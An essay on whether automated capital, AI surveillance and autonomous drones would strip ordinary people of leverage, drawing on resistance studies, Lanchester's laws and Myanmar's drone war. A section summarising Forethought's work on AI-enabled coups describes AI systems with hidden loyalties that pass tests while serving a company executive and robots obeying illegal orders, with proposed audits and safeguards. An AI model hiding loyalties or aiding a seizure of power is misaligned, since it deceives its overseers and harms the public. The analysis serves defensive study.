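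In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out how to divide a secret among people so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the number, but one person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can require three people, or three million. If the secret were a key for commanding machines, people would have to sign each order jointly without assembling the key, since anyone who saw it could keep it.

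Citizens could renew the machines' permission to operate each month, though they could not approve billions of orders a day. Suppose 250 million adults each held a piece of that permission and 90 per cent had to renew. If 5 per cent had died, forgotten or lost their piece, another 12.5 million people could stop the machines by refusing, which would take a large but not impossible movement.

It would be very hard to give real power to groups of only thousands of people, which was the hope expressed in the essay. For 10,000 refusals to stop the machines, more than 99.99 per cent of adults would have to renew every month, and ordinary forgetfulness would shut down the economy. The machines could instead keep running until 10,000 people signed an order to stop, but owners could then escape control by cutting off the machines' communications.

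A working system would make people necessary for production again. In the earlier bargaining example, owners who could produce nothing without everyone else's agreement would have to concede 50 of the 100. They would concede less if the population relied on the same machines for food, because a stoppage would hurt everyone. But refusing to agree would destroy nothing, unlike an attack on a data centre, and people could end the refusal the next day.

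People might sell their pieces, as many Russians sold their vouchers. A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted, but someone can hand over a key. Owners might also remove the lock from their machines or build new ones without it. Preventing this would require inspectors in every chip factory and data centre, and enough force to shut down any site that broke the rules.

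The essay's author expected such a scheme to last only if it applied from the start, and doubted that it could extend beyond one country. Even a few unlocked robot factories, at home or abroad, could make more machines that obeyed only their owners.

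## Repression that needs few people

People without capital might try to overthrow a government or a group of owners that they could not otherwise influence. The argument's sixth premise is that they would lose. Rulers have nearly always had better weapons than the people they ruled, yet uprisings have often succeeded, because rulers needed thousands of people to use those weapons. Obedient machines could end that dependence even if they fought no better than soldiers.

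### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to patrol the capital, question suspects and collect taxes, and these people can refuse orders or change sides. In February 1986 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, sent marines with armoured vehicles against a group of rebel officers in Manila. Civilians, some of them nuns, blocked the road, and the marines turned back rather than drive over them. Other units joined the rebels, and Marcos fled two days later.

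Rulers have learned to choose troops who are less likely to defect. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him and brought in units from other parts of the country. Those units cleared the protesters from the city in June and killed at least hundreds of people. Bahrain's monarchy, which crushed mass protests in 2011, recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad. Troops like these may have few ties to the crowd, but they still want to be paid, and they may worry about what will happen to them if the government falls. Rulers who used machines instead of troops would not have to manage either concern.

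### Defection in past uprisings

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compares 323 nonviolent and violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which tried to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. It counts a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

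Among campaigns that a government met with violence, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success, according to a logistic regression. If we ignore partial successes, defections would raise a campaign's chance of winning from 20 per cent to about 53 per cent. Some of this effect may run the other way, since soldiers are more likely to change sides when a campaign already seems to be winning.

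Security forces defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect of nonviolence on defection, though they had expected it to make soldiers more likely to defect. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without the army or police defecting. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, for instance, civilian officials withdrew their support but the security forces did not. A ruler who automated only the army would still be vulnerable to officials withdrawing their support, but one who also automated the ministries might not be.

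If governments automate repression, foreign help might lose less of its effect than resistance movements' other sources of leverage. Resistance campaigns that openly received aid from another state were more than three times as likely to succeed against a violent government, although international sanctions made no clear difference.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns, 565 of which had ended by 2019. Its definition of success differs slightly from the earlier one in requiring a campaign to win within a year of its peak.

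| Campaigns | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

In the 1990s, as many as 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Governments have since become better at dividing movements from within and provoking them into violence before they have broad support. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. The average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and only 1.3 per cent after 2010, and many movements relied on demonstrations when strikes would have done more damage. According to the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. That figure covers a narrower group of movements, so it cannot be compared directly with Chenoweth's.

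These success rates are probably too high, because historians are more likely to record a movement that grew large than one that the police broke up after its first meeting. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the main limitation of their data. They also left out campaigns for social and economic reform, such as the US civil rights movement, which may be closer to what people without capital would want. Still, governments have been winning more often, which is worrying. Most of the decline in success rates came before governments had much AI, so rulers can defeat most uprisings with human soldiers.

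### If machines carried out the orders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The researchers think AI could make coups possible in those countries in three ways.

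An AI workforce could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles what the robots should do if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes obey the president even when an order is illegal.

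AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might pass every test and seem to serve the army that bought it while serving an executive at the company that built it. The government could then wrongly believe that it controlled its own forces. If companies used AI to develop more AI, a hidden loyalty in one system could spread to its successors.

A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress became very fast, a lead of a few months might give a handful of executives or officials far better strategic advice, persuasion and hacking than anyone else had. They could use this advantage to take power even if soldiers were still human.

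In all three cases, far fewer people would have to cooperate. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 200 people would have about a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, but one that needs 10 would have about a 90 per cent chance. Buying loyalty would also be easier. With $1 billion, a ruler could give 100,000 soldiers $10,000 each, or 100 operators $10 million each.

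Those operators would have a lot of leverage while the ruler still needed them. But the ruler could pick them for loyalty and watch them closely, and would have a strong reason to automate their jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a successful coup leader could eventually replace even close allies with AI.

Even a partly automated armed force could be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. But such a force would require AI and robots far more capable than those of April 2025, and the robots may arrive well after the software. Until they do, a ruler would need people to guard buildings, make arrests and repair machines.

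### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Forethought proposes several safeguards, which would have to be in place before AI is capable of helping with a coup. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup or build hidden loyalties into other systems. Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties, with access to each model's training data and inner workings. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control all of it. AI companies would also share their most capable systems with legislators and oversight bodies, so that a president would not be the only one with good advice.

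One safeguard would be to prevent any single person from commanding enough machines to seize power. Orders would need approval from several senior officials, and judges might also have a veto. If an illegal order needed three approvals, and each official independently had a 10 per cent chance of approving it, the order would go through once in a thousand attempts. That protection would mostly disappear if the president could appoint all three officials.

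Machines built to refuse illegal orders could do so more reliably than soldiers, because they could not be frightened or bribed. But they would have to distinguish legal orders from illegal ones, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say they do not know how an AI system should handle this. They also acknowledge that leaders could use AI to write persuasive legal justifications for a coup.

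Lawful orders could also ruin people without capital. The enclosure acts that took common land from English villagers were legal. A robot that always followed the law would have refused to help overthrow Parliament, but it would have helped fence off the commons. Human soldiers and police have sometimes refused lawful orders because they thought the orders were wrong. Law-abiding machines would therefore protect people only as well as the law did, and would be most useful where most people could still vote to change it.

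A ruler determined to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that many would-be dictators are opportunists who act only when power is within easy reach. They also point out that today's powerful people do not know which of them would end up in command, so they all have a reason to agree on limits now. The second point is a good argument for acting early, but it weakens as soon as one of them is clearly ahead.

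### Surveillance before a crowd forms

A government that could find and stop organisers early would face few crowds, so it would seldom depend on its soldiers being loyal enough to fire on one.

Until recently, close surveillance took many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. That October, about 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. Censorship also took many workers. Chinese state media reported in 2013 that about two million people monitored opinion online. An AI system could read every message, recognise faces on thousands of cameras and flag people who seemed likely to protest, without relying on informers who might warn their friends.

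The best evidence that such technology reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matches reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

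It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police bought the most AI where they had seen trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem that AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. They predicted when unrest was likely in each area from 18 weather measures and whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Then they compared how much the same kind of weather increased unrest in places with more and less police AI.

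Protest-friendly weather led to about a quarter fewer extra protests where police had one standard deviation more AI, and about half as many where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, nor did AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because areas with police AI were richer or better governed.

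The results are only moderately strong. In two of the four versions of the main test, the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and news reports miss many protests. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Local protests that depend on the weather are very different from a revolution. But police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This is direct evidence of repression that needs fewer people, though police were still required.

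In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court found it likely that police had used facial recognition to identify him and, days later, to arrest him on the metro. In 2025 United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on headscarves. These cases suggest that police can now pursue acts of defiance that were once too small to be worth investigating, though neither shows how many protests the technology prevented.

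Surveillance and obedient machines would both lower p, the chance of success in the earlier condition for revolt. If surveillance worked well enough, crowds would rarely form, so few people would find out how soldiers or machines would respond to one.

### Who would command the machines

People who make this argument usually assume that the owners of capital would also command the soldiers and police, or the machines that replaced them. Noah Smith's Robot Lords, for instance, own both the farms and the guards. In most countries today, the state commands the army while others own the capital, and it is not obvious that automation would put one group in control of both.

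Owners might control the state, as Colorado's mine owners partly did in 1914. During a long strike, they helped pay for the state's National Guard, which enlisted some of their company guards. The Guard attacked the strikers' camp at Ludlow, where about 20 people died, including 11 children. President Wilson then sent in federal troops, who disarmed both sides. The strikers lost, but they could at least hope for help from a federal government that the mine owners did not control. If the owners of automated industry controlled the national government as well, people without capital would have no higher authority to appeal to.

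The state might control the owners instead. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003, and the state soon took over most of his oil company. In a dictatorship with automated forces, capital owners might have hardly more leverage than anyone else, because the ruler could take their machines and run them without the owners' help. In a democracy, state control of the owners would probably be the best arrangement for people without capital, since they could elect the people who gave the orders. The sixth premise would then depend on the fifth, that elections would stop working once nobody needed the voters.

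Owners might also have their own forces. By the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company had an army about twice the size of Britain's. It governed much of India for the benefit of its shareholders, and it had kept collecting land tax in Bengal during the 1770 famine, which may have killed millions. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers mutinied. The British government suppressed the rebellion and took over the company's territory the following year. The mass defection led to the end of the company's rule, but its Indian subjects came under the British state instead of governing themselves.

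A company with robot guards would not have to fear a mutiny. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a company with a large lead in AI could build an industrial base it could quickly convert to military use. Rivalry between several such companies would help ordinary people only if those people could still contribute to a fight. People ruled by a company would also have no vote unless they owned its shares.

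### The US government and Anthropic in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 tested the balance of power between the US government and an AI company. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two uses would matter most to a government that wanted to control its population with few people.

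According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

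The courts disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's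 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Although Anthropic owned the model, the department commanded the copies it was using. This is strong evidence that owning an AI system does not guarantee control over what it does for an army.

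The dispute also exposed a weakness in Forethought's proposals that governments buy from several suppliers and accept limits on use in their contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to build a hidden loyalty into the whole force, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that insists on limits. To stop a government from avoiding limits this way, all the suppliers would have to insist on the same ones, or the legislature would have to write them into law.

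Even so, Anthropic had some leverage. The department kept negotiating with it right after the ban, writing that "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Anthropic also survived, and its stock market listing went ahead in November.

The government acted more directly on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events. The government forced the withdrawal without owning any part of Anthropic or sending soldiers. OpenAI also initially limited the release of a model at the government's request.

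In 2026, the US government had more control over AI owners than they had over it, though courts still limited what it could do. This is evidence against a future in which owners command robot armies, but it is only mildly reassuring for people without capital. The government was using its power over Anthropic partly to remove a limit on the surveillance of Americans, and the people who might be watched had no part in the negotiations.

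Some people tried to influence the outcome from outside. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic and could have gained from its exclusion, but they still needed their staff. If AI took over their jobs, the employees could no longer threaten to resign, though they could still file briefs.

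## Drone swarms and the advantage of numbers

If machines never change sides, an uprising cannot win in the usual way, by getting soldiers to stop fighting, and would have to defeat the machines. People without capital would vastly outnumber capital owners, and larger forces have often defeated better-armed ones. But a small group that could never recruit a million soldiers might be able to buy a million drones, and it would then be unclear which side had the larger force.

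### Cheap weapons and weapons without people

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell proposed in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despots tend to rule when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical ones. He thought the musket had helped the American and French revolutions to succeed because workshops almost anywhere could make it. He feared that the atom bomb, which was as hard to produce as a battleship, would leave oppressed people with no power to revolt. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have ended the centralised police state, or returned the world to barbarism.

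By Orwell's rule, a drone looks like a democratic weapon. A rebel drone commander in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) says an attack drone can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

Noah Smith reaches the opposite conclusion in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014), though he agrees that cheap guns gave ordinary people power. A farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had practised war all his life. Bombers and tanks could later destroy infantry, but they cost so much that guerrillas with cheap rifles could still wear down a rich country, as they did in Afghanistan and Iraq. Smith expects ordinary people to lose this power when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale.

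Orwell and Smith disagree less than they seem to. Every cheap weapon Orwell knew of needed someone to hold it, so an army with a thousand rifles also needed a thousand willing people. A drone with a human pilot is similar, and might help a rebellion as the rifle did. But if drones can fly and fight by themselves, a low price helps whoever has the most money. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition people often leave out when they quote him.

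Both views oversimplify the history. In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) introduces a newer essay by Smith and calls it broadly right, but he says the decline of massed infantry began in the nineteenth century. Once defenders had cheap rifles and then machine guns, a successful attack required very expensive forces, such as armoured divisions and bomber fleets. Guns may therefore have been better for holding out against a government than for overthrowing one.

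### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that the advantage of having more fighters depends on how many enemies each fighter can reach.

Suppose first that everyone fights one against one, as swordsmen might in a narrow pass. The larger side's extra fighters have to wait their turn, so they help only by replacing those who fall. A side's strength is then its number of fighters multiplied by the effectiveness of each, a relationship known as Lanchester's linear law.

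With modern weapons, everyone may be able to aim at any enemy. The larger side then fires more shots, and its opponents also have to spread their own fire over more targets. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are the rates at which each fighter puts enemies out of action, the losses are:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The sides are therefore evenly matched when:

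aA² = bB²

A side's strength now depends on the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law. If 1,000 fighters meet 500 equally good ones and fight to the end, the larger side has 500 survivors under the linear law and 866 under the square law.

Now suppose that a million people fight 10,000 machines, a ratio of 100 to 1. Under the linear law, each machine has to be 100 times as effective as a person for the sides to be evenly matched. Under the square law, it has to be 10,000 times as effective. That seems to favour the population enormously, but only if all million people can fight at once. If the machines can attack separate groups one at a time, the requirement falls:

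| How the million people fight | Effectiveness each machine needs, compared with a person |
|---|---|
| All together, with aimed fire | 10,000 times |
| In 100 separate groups, with aimed fire | 100 times |
| In 1,000 separate groups, with aimed fire | 10 times |
| One against one | 100 times |

If the machines can move quickly and the people can't, a ruler could fight a population spread over a thousand towns one town at a time. Surveillance that stops people from gathering would therefore help a ruler win battles as well as prevent protests.

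Guerrillas have traditionally made up for small numbers by hiding. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to ambushes, in which the guerrillas can see the soldiers but the soldiers can only fire blindly into the forest. A small force can beat a much larger one this way. Drones with heat-sensing cameras partly remove this advantage by helping the army aim.

The largest change is in the numbers on each side. Under the square law, having ten times as many machines adds as much fighting strength as making each one 100 times better. At $500 each, a million drones would cost $500 million. One for each of about 270 million American adults would cost $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the United States spends on its military in a year. If those drones needed no pilots, their owners would no longer be outnumbered, and the population would lose its advantage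 under the square law.

This comparison is rough. Many cheap drones explode on impact, so they are closer to ammunition than to soldiers, and the side that can replace them faster has an advantage that the equations don't include. Real battles also follow the laws only loosely. The square law matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 quite well, but researchers found that none of the standard versions fitted the tank battle at Kursk. A side that wins a battle may still be unable to govern the people it has beaten.

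### When states needed mass armies

If technology determines how many fighters a state needs, armies should have grown and shrunk as technology changed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tests this with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Its main analysis uses 443 observations, each of one country in one year of war, and controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography.

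| Century | Average size of armed forces in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, soldiers had to find much of their food on the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply such an army, and the telegraph could carry its orders. Onorato and colleagues set the turning point at 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in war. After that year, wartime forces were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. Countries also had about 44,000 more soldiers for every extra 1,000 kilometres of track.

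The second turning point was 1970, around the time that effective cruise missiles let states hit distant targets precisely. Forces then shrank by about 1.2 million people, and the share of the population in uniform fell by 2 percentage points. The researchers found no comparable change after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army.

The evidence is fairly strong for railways but weaker for missiles, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the countries with cruise missiles were developing many other weapons too. The results also depend heavily on the two world wars and change when both are left out.

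The study supports Smith's claim that weapons determine how many people a state needs to fight. But it fits poorly with the claim that people lose their freedom when armies stop needing them. Spain, South Korea, Poland and many other countries became democracies after 1970, while great powers were managing with smaller armies. People in those countries could still strike, and their rulers still needed some soldiers. Losing military value may therefore be much less dangerous when people keep their economic value, which they would lose under full automation.

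### Better weapons and fewer new democracies

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) examines how weapons affect power inside a country. It records when every independent state between 1820 and 2010 acquired each of 29 types of weapon, from flintlock muskets to combat helicopters, and uses the number of types a state had acquired to measure how advanced its arsenal was.

Autocracies with the most advanced arms were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in any given year than those with the least advanced, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms* adds that autocracies with better weapons than the median were only half as likely to democratise as the others, after taking income into account. Small yearly differences add up, so a country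 with a 2.6 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year has about a 73 per cent chance of doing so within 50 years, compared with about 48 per cent for a country with a 1.3 per cent yearly chance.

Rulers who fear a revolt may buy more weapons, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's arsenal from the weapons other countries had, giving nearby countries more weight. A government is more likely to have tanks if its neighbours do, whether or not its own citizens are planning a revolt. Using these predictions, Hariri and Wingender concluded that advanced weapons prevent democratisation.

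Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. They gave newer weapons more weight, and then left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results barely changed, although some became less statistically significant.

They were less sure about the evidence for cause and effect. The method works only if neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics through its own arsenal, not through other routes such as trade or war. Hariri and Wingender had found no significant link between their predictions and income, trade, wars or smaller military disputes. Sen and colleagues compared these links with what chance alone produced when they shuffled the predictions among the data 1,000 times, and all four appeared significant. They caution that limited computing power forced them to use a simplified version of this test. The pattern seems solid, but it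 is less certain how much of it the weapons cause.

*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) also found that when people began to resist an autocratic government whose weapons were less advanced than the median, the chance of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year later. Resistance made no clear difference when the government's weapons were more advanced.

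Advanced weapons reduced the chance of every kind of regime change except military coups. This exception makes sense if the weapons still need soldiers, who can turn them on the ruler. Replacing those soldiers with obedient machines might make coups less likely too.

Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule with approval, but their explanation differs from it. A tank costs far more than a musket but does more damage per dollar and per soldier. It helps a ruler, despite its cost, because a small loyal force can use it against a large crowd. If drones let an even smaller force do even more damage, they could help rulers even though they are cheap. The 2023 study could not test this because none of its 29 weapons was a drone.

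### Myanmar's war

Myanmar is the closest test so far of whether a population with cheap drones can defeat a better-armed state. In February 2021 its army overthrew the elected government and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many survivors joined new armed groups, which allied with ethnic armies that had been fighting for autonomy for decades. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes the drone war that followed.

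The army had about 350,000 personnel, an air force, artillery and the state's income from oil and gas. Some of the new groups had hardly any rifles or ammunition. But many of their members had grown up with the internet, and farmers in Myanmar already used drones to spray crops. The rebels bought commercial drones online, brought them in from China and Thailand, and learned to use them partly from videos of the war in Ukraine. They could now attack fortified positions from the air on a scale Myanmar's rebels had never managed before. Videos of the attacks also helped them raise money and persuaded others to join.

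Their greatest success began in October 2023, when three of the strongest ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027, after buying drones for months. They probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs, often from many drones at once. Other groups then attacked elsewhere, and in the first eight months of 2024 the resistance captured nearly a hundred towns. By late that year the army had stable control of only 21 per cent of the country, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites, while resistance groups held more than 40 per cent.

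The offensive also succeeded because years of fighting had worn the army down, and because the ethnic armies coordinated well and used captured artillery against it. But Arnold considers drones essential, since the rebels had no other way to bomb fortified towns. ACLED, a research group that tracks conflicts, had counted over 2,100 resistance drone strikes at more than 600 places by July 2025.

The army responded by buying 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a drone directorate with Chinese and Russian help. It also gave its bases and units Chinese and Russian jammers, which block the signals between a drone and its pilot. In November 2024 China began restricting exports of drones and parts to Myanmar at the army's request. This made the rebels' purchases slower and more expensive, though smugglers still brought in some supplies.

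ACLED counted over 130 drone attacks by resistance groups in January 2024, and five or six by the army. In February 2025, it counted nearly 50 by the army and fewer than 40 by the resistance. ACLED analyst Su Mon Thant told DW that the rebels might spend three months trying to get two drones, while the army could order a thousand at once. The low price had helped the rebels most while the army ignored cheap drones. Once both sides wanted them, the side with more money and better suppliers could buy more.

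But the army still needed people. It introduced conscription in February 2024 and used more than 70,000 conscripts in its offensives the next year. By August 2025 it had reopened several major roads and retaken some important towns, but not most of the towns it had lost. Arnold argues that drones are most useful in concentrated battles around towns and cannot replace the soldiers who have to occupy the countryside afterwards.

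Some of the army's gains came from diplomacy. China wanted to protect its pipelines and trade routes, so it pressed ethnic armies to return territory they had won. They gave back the city of Lashio and the ruby-mining centre of Mogok, as Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* recounts. The resistance could still reach well-defended places in February 2026, when drones destroyed a radar station at an air base in the north and damaged a passenger plane at a nearby airport. No group admitted to hitting the plane.

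Later in 2026 the army was advancing in several regions, though not everywhere. In June it said it had regained most of a road more than 120 miles long in the north-west, according to Burma News International's *Junta pushes offensive along Monywa–Kalewa Road*. That summer the resistance recovered positions it had lost during a month-long offensive in the far north, according to the network's *Resistance forces retake key positions on Southern Kachin State frontline*.

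In late October, hundreds of troops were trying to recapture oilfields that the resistance still held (DVB, *Hundreds of troops advance across Magway Region to recapture resistance-held oilfields*, 2026). In November, state media announced that the army had taken a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). At about the same time, resistance officials said the army had turned to attack drones near the Thai border, where it had lost many infantry and Thailand had complained about stray shells (Karen News, *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). Nearly six years after the coup, the army was stronger than it had been in 2024 but had not won.

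Myanmar has about 54 million people, but its army of 350,000 was larger than all the groups fighting it put together. Most people who opposed the army gave money, food or shelter, or refused to join up. This helped force the army to fight in too many places at once and left it short of recruits, effects that Lanchester's laws do not describe. A ruler with enough autonomous machines would have less trouble with either problem.

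The rebels also had advantages that people without capital might lack. They held territory, including mountains where ethnic armies had survived for decades, and they could cross borders into other countries. Above all, they could buy drones from foreign companies that had no stake in the war. If the owners of capital controlled all the drone factories, they could refuse to sell to people resisting them. The war is good evidence that cheap drones can help a rebellion while a government is slow to adopt them, but people facing a fully automated army would probably do worse than the rebels did.

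But people without capital might do better than Myanmar's resistance if a rival government or a rival group of owners armed them. Myanmar's army had two powerful foreign suppliers, while the resistance received no comparable help from any state.

### How autonomous drones had become by 2026

A drone swarm consists of many uncrewed machines that coordinate with one another and have few or no human operators. Thousands of drones that each have a pilot are not a swarm in this sense, even if they all attack at once. Most of the drones used in Myanmar and Ukraine have had individual pilots.

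In *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman on the war in Ukraine in late 2025. Drones were causing most of the daily casualties, and drones and artillery together threatened anyone within 20 to 25 kilometres of the front. But people flew the drones, and each side hunted the other's pilots. Fog, wind and rain made drones much less useful. Smith points out that the supply of skilled pilots limited how many drones an army could use at once.

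Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows this limit. It used 117 drones, and President Zelensky said each had its own operator. Many newer drones can follow a target by themselves over the last stretch of a flight, which helps if the signal fails, but a person has usually chosen the target.

Ukraine has also used small swarms in combat. By September 2025, its forces had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had one drone to scout and two to drop bombs. A person approved the attack, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when. Three people could run the group instead of nine, but that was still one person for every drone. At that ratio, a million drones would need about a million people, so such swarms would not let a few owners outnumber a population.

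American trials have achieved much higher ratios. In a military exercise in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 air and ground vehicles at once, though they were not under fire. Equipping the armed forces has been slower. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. In January 2026 it offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let commanders direct a swarm in ordinary language, which suggests it did not yet have a satisfactory system. The US Army had meanwhile planned to buy at least a million drones, many of which would need pilots unless such software worked.

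China has shown larger swarms in public. In January 2026 its state television reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Chinese companies have flown more than 10,000 at once in light shows, but those drones follow routes planned in advance, and no one tries to jam them or shoot them down. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its military swarms have not faced a capable enemy.

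Combat in Ukraine is therefore better evidence than the demonstrations of what swarms could do in 2025, but the demonstrations may be a better guide to where the technology is going. AI has been improving quickly, and the US government's dispute with Anthropic over lethal autonomous warfare suggests that the government wants to keep the option of using it.

A small group could use drones to outnumber a much larger one even if the drones were not fully autonomous. If one operator could control 200 drones in a real battle, 5,000 operators could control a million. Those operators could still refuse orders, and for now they would depend on many other people to launch and repair the drones and to guard captured territory.

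## Robotic supply chains and who can replace losses

Fighting destroys machines quickly, so an owner who began a war with a million drones might have only a fraction left a few months later. From then on, the owner's strength would depend mostly on how fast factories could make more.

### Why replacement matters more than the first stock

Suppose a fleet loses 20 per cent of its machines every month and gains 3,000 new ones. If it has N machines at the start of a month, a month later it has:

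0.8N + 3,000

The fleet settles at 15,000 machines whatever its starting size, because at that point the 20 per cent it loses equals the 3,000 it gains. A larger fleet would shrink and a smaller one would grow.

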